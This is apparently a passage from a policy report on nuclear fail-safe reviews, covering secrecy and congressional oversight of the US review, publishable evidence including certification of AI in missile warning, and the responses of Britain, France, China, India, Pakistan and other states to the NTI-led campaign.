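The main objection to this kind of review is that it may change little, or may simply reassure people. Suppose reviewers find that an attacker could easily corrupt the data from a radar. The officials who would have to fix the fault are probably the ones who run the radar, and they have other uses for the money. If they delay the repair, outside scientists and journalists can't complain, because they don't know about the fault. The government can still truthfully announce that independent experts have examined the whole system.

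Reassurance can also lead governments to take more risks, as the turn-back procedure for bombers did in 1958. A government today that believed reviewers had dealt with the danger of a false warning might feel safer keeping its missiles ready for a quick launch, or adding AI to the systems that advise the president.

There is still a good case for secrecy. Reviewers cannot judge a launch procedure they are not allowed to see, and a public list of faults would help the attackers the review is meant to stop. Officials are also more likely to admit a weakness in private. The coded locks on US submarines came out of a largely secret process, which shows that a classified review can lead to real change.

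Congress is supposed to oversee what the public cannot see. Its defense committees can hear classified findings, question officials and withhold funding. They also have regular chances to follow up. Under Section 491 of Title 10, the defense secretary must brief them on nuclear strategy and plans by March 15 each year, and the U.S. Code also lists a biannual briefing on nuclear weapons. Berghofer, writing about Britain and France, expects political oversight to "undoubtedly lead to more stringent implementation" of safety and security measures.

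"Undoubtedly" is too strong, at least for the United States. *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* argues that Congress has been "overly deferential to claims from the nuclear enterprise" and has not used the tools it has. The essay's author writes as a member of Congress, and the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico reposted it. Some of Congress's reporting rules have also lapsed or loosened. In 2017 Congress created an intelligence center to protect NC3 and required yearly reports on the center's work, but that requirement ended on December 31, 2021, four days after Section 1644 became law. The 2024 act that contains the AI policy also retitled an annual report on nuclear forces and their command system as a biennial one.

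These are small signs, and lawmakers may be asking hard questions in private. But a briefing helps only if the committees ask a year later what officials have fixed, and nothing public shows that they have done this for the second review. Outsiders therefore have no good reason yet to credit the review with making a launch by mistake less likely, though the objection doesn't prove that the review failed.

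### Evidence the government could publish

The government could release quite a lot without helping an attacker, starting with the reviewers' names, their past employers and the questions they had to answer. These details wouldn't reveal how a weapon works, and they would let outsiders judge whether the group was independent and whether it included people who understand AI.

The Pentagon could also publish how many recommendations it accepted, rejected, funded and completed, grouped under broad headings such as weapons, communications and warning. These counts alone can mislead, since 40 changes to training manuals may do less than one new lock. A body such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, could check the classified details and publish a short judgment on whether the important work was done.

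Some hardware, such as the submarine locks, is also safe to disclose. An enemy who knows a lock exists still doesn't have the code, and knowing about it may reassure other governments.

Congress could require a certification for AI like the one it required for Chinese equipment. The defense secretary would state whether any AI system is an essential part of missile warning or of the intelligence that reaches the president in a nuclear crisis. This would require someone to check, which the 2024 policy does not. The answer could be a single public sentence, with the list of systems in a classified annex.

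Failures are harder to report safely. For part of 2013, Section 491 required the secretary to notify the defense committees within 14 days of learning of an "anomaly" in NC3, meaning any unplanned, irregular or abnormal event, whatever its cause. Congress removed the rule from that section in December 2013. A yearly public total based on the same definition would show whether faults were becoming more common, though a rise could also mean that operators had become better at noticing them. Intruders might learn from a prompt, detailed count whether anyone had detected them, so the government would need to delay and combine the figures.

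A date for the next review would be the easiest thing to publish, because it would contain no information about any weapon. More than 30 years passed between the first review and the second, and the AI systems that militaries use now are already very different from those of 2024. The president or Congress could set a fixed interval between reviews in a fully public order or law.

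## Have other nuclear-armed states taken up the proposal?

As far as is publicly known, the United States is still the only nuclear-armed state to have conducted a fail-safe review, and NTI mentions no other in its accounts of meetings up to May 2026. British officials oppose an independent review on the American model, and French officials see no need for one. The campaign has found interested partners in China, India and Pakistan, but they are mostly former officials and academics who cannot commit their governments.

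Most of the contact has been through Track 2 dialogue, in which nobody speaks for a government, or Track 1.5 dialogue, which officials join. APLN and the European Leadership Network (ELN) have run workshops for five countries since 2024 with NTI's support, and published an agreed summary of each. The summaries from Beijing, London and Paris all contain a line describing fail-safe as an initiative "by which all countries benefit", so the organizers probably drafted it. Participants' objections are better evidence of what governments think.

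### Britain

Hansard's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) records that on March 6, 2023, Lord Browne of Ladyton asked the government in the House of Lords what it thought of the planned American review and whether it would carry out a similar one. Des Browne is a former defence secretary and NTI's vice chair, so the question came from the campaign itself and was not a sign of wider concern in Parliament. Baroness Goldie, a defence minister, declined to comment on the American plans and expressed "absolute confidence" in the British deterrent. She pointed to a program that checks the weapons' safety and reliability, and to regulation inside and outside the Ministry of Defence. She also noted that the United States did not carry out such reviews regularly, as its last one dated from 1991.

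Lord Reid, another former defence secretary, asked whether AI and automation were eroding people's ability to override a machine's mistake. Goldie replied that Britain would keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI, a pledge that does not require a review. When another peer asked directly whether Britain would follow the American example, she repeated that Britain's existing structures were robust.

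British officials gave fuller reasons at a Track 1.5 meeting in London in October 2024. According to NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), they said Britain already has a continuous in-house review, and the United States independently checks British arrangements every year under a 1958 defence agreement. Britain has only one nuclear weapon system, while the United States has many. The officials conceded that outsiders could in theory "review the reviewers", but thought the extra work might be redundant.

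These are reasonable points, and a yearly check may well catch more problems than a review held every 30 years. It is harder to judge how independent the British process is. The fullest public description NTI could find is a 2016 blog post by John Gower, a retired rear admiral who oversaw the deterrent at the ministry. The group that assessed the deterrent's vulnerabilities worked for him, which makes the process look more like the Pentagon's assessments of its own systems than like Kirkpatrick's committee. The American check is external, but the United States supplies Britain's missiles and may share its blind spots. Parliament can't judge the process's independence either, because ministers do not discuss the review mechanisms even there. The officials in London were cautiously interested in changing that.

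### France

French officials also trust their existing system, and they can cite more public law to support it. The *contrôle gouvernemental*, or government control, is the part of France's Defence Code that sets out how the state keeps its nuclear weapons safe and under political authority. It separates the people who would carry out a launch order from those responsible for security. NTI's *European Leadership Network–France Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) adds that a gendarmerie unit outside the chief of staff's command carries out some of the checks, and that members of parliament can question the people in charge. Staff also report problems too small to count as incidents, in case several combine into something serious. In February 2024 the president updated the rules because critical computer systems had become more vulnerable.

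French has no equivalent of the term "fail-safe", so the organizers of the Paris meeting in October 2024 used a phrase meaning "ensuring the safety of nuclear weapons". Berghofer writes that French officials tend to refuse the term because they regard the *contrôle gouvernemental* as specific to the French arsenal. Accepting an American label might also imply that France needed an American kind of review, whereas the French say their own safeguards helped to inspire Kirkpatrick's review.

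The participants in Paris nevertheless agreed that the *contrôle gouvernemental* is not the same as a fail-safe review. One of its main purposes is to ensure that only the president can launch a nuclear strike. This protects strongly against unauthorized use but does little by itself to help a president who has received a false warning. The gendarmes may be independent enough to catch an officer breaking a rule, but a fail-safe review should also look for gaps in the rules. French officials saw no immediate need for anyone to examine their existing review mechanisms.

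### China

The campaign's Chinese partner is the Grandview Institution, a think tank that hosted a first dialogue in Beijing in October 2024. Former American and Asian officials and experts met Chinese experts and current and former Chinese officials. According to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*, they agreed that internal reviews are valuable, that retired scientists, officers and defense officials could carry them out, and that foreign inspectors would not take part. They also discussed promises not to use nuclear weapons first, post-launch destruct devices, and sharing early-warning data.

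The participants had trouble finding a short phrase for the idea in Chinese military language that leaders would understand. One candidate means "management of the consequences of nuclear weapons accidents", others refer to losing control of nuclear weapons, and another means roughly "safeguarding unintentional nuclear use". A ministry could do quite different work under each name. The first covers only work done after an accident. Phrases about losing control leave out a leader who orders a launch because of a false warning, since that leader still controls the weapons. The last phrase might cover that case, if a deliberate order based on a mistake counts as unintentional.

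Two months later Zhu (2024), a Grandview scholar, published a case for regular reviews in *Nuclear Fail-Safe*. It draws on accidents such as the 2007 flight of an American bomber carrying six nuclear-armed missiles that crews had loaded by mistake. The rules should have prevented this, but people took shortcuts. Zhu concludes that governments must check whether people follow their safeguards. The accidents in the article are all American or Russian. Zhu cites scholars who believe that China's no-first-use policy allows it to store warheads apart from missiles, which would give leaders more time in a crisis. Zhu expects China to welcome American experience with reviews, and perhaps to offer its own views if it does not feel pressured.

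The Chinese government acknowledges no weakness that a review might find. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' report to that year's NPT conference, claims that China's nuclear weapons "have never had any safety or security problems", which outsiders cannot check. The report also describes work to improve early warning and rapid response. This work could weaken the protection Zhu describes, because a state that can detect missiles in flight and respond quickly can also respond quickly to a false warning.

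Moniz and Nunn led the American delegation to a second dialogue in October 2025, which included James Ellis, a former commander of US nuclear forces. APLN (2025) lists the Chinese scholars Shen Dingli and Wu Riqiang among the participants. The delegation also met representatives of China's foreign ministry, but NTI does not report what they thought of the proposal.

The organizers left the talks with an outline of a workplan, described in NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*. They would promote a review in China, while NTI would press the US government to act on the findings of its own second review. They also hoped to raise the talks to Track 1.5, hold a workshop for all the P5 countries and obtain a joint statement from the P5 or from the United States and China. The participants agreed that a review needs a commitment from a country's leaders, but no Chinese leader has publicly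 made one.

The plan included two events in 2026. One was an arms control forum in Changsha, hosted by China's defense ministry, which had invited American participants. It seems to have gone ahead. Secure World Foundation's *3rd Yuelu Arms Control Forum* (2026) describes a meeting there on July 6–8, hosted by the National University of Defense Technology and attended by senior defense and foreign ministry officials. It lists cybersecurity, space and AI governance among the topics, but doesn't mention fail-safe reviews or NTI. The other event, a third fail-safe dialogue in Beijing around October, is harder to confirm. A headline from that autumn in APLN's *Weekly Newsletters* refers to "our latest US-China dialogue", but this may mean a separate dialogue that APLN runs on US-China relations.

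### India and Pakistan

At a workshop in New Delhi in February 2025, Indian participants, some of them serving officials, generally accepted the value of independent reviews but argued that India's forces face fewer day-to-day risks. According to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), they said that India's no-first-use policy lets it keep its forces on low alert and its weapons unassembled, which leaves fewer chances for unauthorized use. They wanted the type and frequency of any review to reflect this.

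The Americans assured them that a fail-safe review is independent of nuclear doctrine and posture. It would test technical resilience, for example whether an adversary could tamper with the supply of components. A few months earlier, participants in Beijing and London had agreed that a review might also cover nuclear policy and force posture. Supporters' disagreement about a review's scope has therefore carried over into the dialogues, and two governments could both agree to a review but have different scopes in mind.

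At an online workshop in March 2025, Pakistani participants asked how a state could prove to others that it had completed a review if the results stayed secret. They thought fail-safe measures would be credible only as part of bilateral or multilateral arrangements, according to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). The Americans replied that each government could decide what to share, including whether to reveal that a review had taken place. That protects secrets but doesn't solve the problem, because a Pakistani review that India never heard about would not reassure India, even if it made Pakistan's weapons safer.

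Two months later India and Pakistan fought for several days, and India launched airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. The dialogue continued, and it became Track 1.5 when officials joined the second workshop in May 2026. According to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), the participants discussed a "modular" review, in which a state would begin with one technology or program and widen the review later. They suggested that the United States might use the same method to update the AI part of its 2022–2024 review.

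A modular review is probably the most realistic offer the campaign has made to a wary government, but a narrow first module could miss faults that arise between institutions. NTI notes that several Pakistani bodies manage nuclear risks and that only a few people have a day-to-day view of risks across the whole system. The participants therefore wanted each module to test how one part interacts with the others in a crisis. The organizers plan another dialogue in 2027.

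Commentators in both countries have developed the idea. APLN's *Arms Control* page features a proposal by Sanjay Mahindru for a Nuclear Risk Reduction Review mechanism in India. In a July 2026 commentary in APLN's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe in the Asia-Pacific*, Syed Ali Zia Jaffery argues that reviews could reduce risk by improving resilience and transparency. This transparency would require governments to reveal more than the campaign asks. Neither commentary is evidence of government policy.

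### Russia, Israel and North Korea

Russia and the United States hold most of the world's nuclear weapons, but very little is public about Russia's response. The evidence below does not establish what the Russian government thinks. ELN (2025) reports meeting Russian experts online to learn about Russian attitudes to such reviews, but Russia is not among the five countries for which APLN lists agreed workshop summaries. Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, was an author of the campaign's 2023 group statement but did not sign the 2026 one. The only signatory of the 2026 statement with a Russian affiliation is an independent researcher listed under both Russia and Greece.

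APLN lists no workshop with Israel or North Korea either. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could not easily announce a review of them. APLN (2026) reports that North Korea declared its nuclear status "final and irreversible" in July 2026. That makes disarmament talks unlikely, but North Korea could still be interested in preventing accidents.

### The search for a joint statement

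The campaign has also sought endorsements from groups of states. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2023, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, a network of mostly former officials and experts, called on all nuclear-armed states to conduct internal fail-safe reviews. Serving governments took up the idea in May 2025, when the Stockholm Initiative published a working paper on emerging technologies that, according to Berghofer, called on the nuclear-weapon states to review their fail-safe mechanisms regularly. The paper is a diplomatic gain for the campaign, though none of the Initiative's member states has nuclear weapons.

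In February 2026, 75 senior figures asked the P5 to consider a joint statement in support of fail-safe at the NPT Review Conference that began in April. They included Jehangir Karamat, a former chief of Pakistan's army, and Amit Sharma, a former commander of India's nuclear forces. Their appeal, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), is milder than the 2023 one. It calls on nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, which "could include" internal reviews, but does not call for independent reviewers. The organizers may have softened the appeal in response to the answers they had received in London and Paris.

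It is not clear whether the P5 issued such a statement. APLN's list of campaign documents includes the February request but no P5 reply, though the list consists mostly of the campaign's own publications. The conference ended in May without an agreed outcome. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. According to APLN (2026), Manpreet Sethi and Hree Samudra found that wording on risk reduction and other subjects changed or disappeared between drafts. Neither account establishes whether any draft mentioned fail-safe reviews, but the conference adopted no draft.

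The United States and China have one joint statement on a related subject. In November 2024, five weeks after the first Beijing dialogue, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was only a political declaration, and it did not commit either government to examine its warning systems or safeguards. Perry World House wrote in November 2026 that governments had not yet made formal commitments to renounce AI launch decisions. Still, the two leaders agreed on a sentence about nuclear safety without negotiating a treaty, and the campaign was asking the P5 for no more than that.

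### Why governments and their critics hesitate

Some states without nuclear weapons fear that nuclear powers will offer risk reduction as a substitute for disarmament. Berghofer accepts that this concern is "not unfounded", but replies that the two are complementary and that states should have to explain how they keep their weapons safe for as long as they have them. The Kirkpatrick committee is a good precedent for pursuing both at once, since it worked while Washington and Moscow were agreeing to deep cuts in their arsenals.

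But some arguments made by supporters of fail-safe reviews could reasonably lead a disarmament diplomat to suspect that governments would use the reviews to make nuclear weapons more acceptable. Berghofer suggests that a British paper on safeguards could help a government campaign to build public support for the deterrent. Participants in Paris thought that greater transparency could "counter anti-deterrence voices".

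Governments with nuclear weapons are more worried about revealing their weaknesses. The campaign answers that they need not publish anything, and that reviewers should promise staff they will not be punished for disclosing faults. The Biden administration released no part of the second US review because, as NTI explains, officials feared that publishing some of it would create an expectation that other states do the same, making them less likely to hold reviews. The reasoning is plausible, but the secrecy also deprived the campaign of its best example. Pakistani experts who ask how anyone would know that a review had taken place cannot look at the American one to see what it achieved.

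The NPT recognizes only the P5 as nuclear-weapon states, and participants in the 2025 Beijing dialogue warned that outreach to India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan might seem to grant them equal standing. They proposed unofficial "Track 2" talks with each country, led by either the American or the Chinese side, depending on which had the closer relationship. Presumably the Chinese side would lead talks with North Korea and the American side would lead talks with Israel. Because nobody in such talks speaks for a government, they avoid the question of recognition but cannot produce a commitment. A P5 statement would carry the authority of governments, but it would not bind India or Pakistan.
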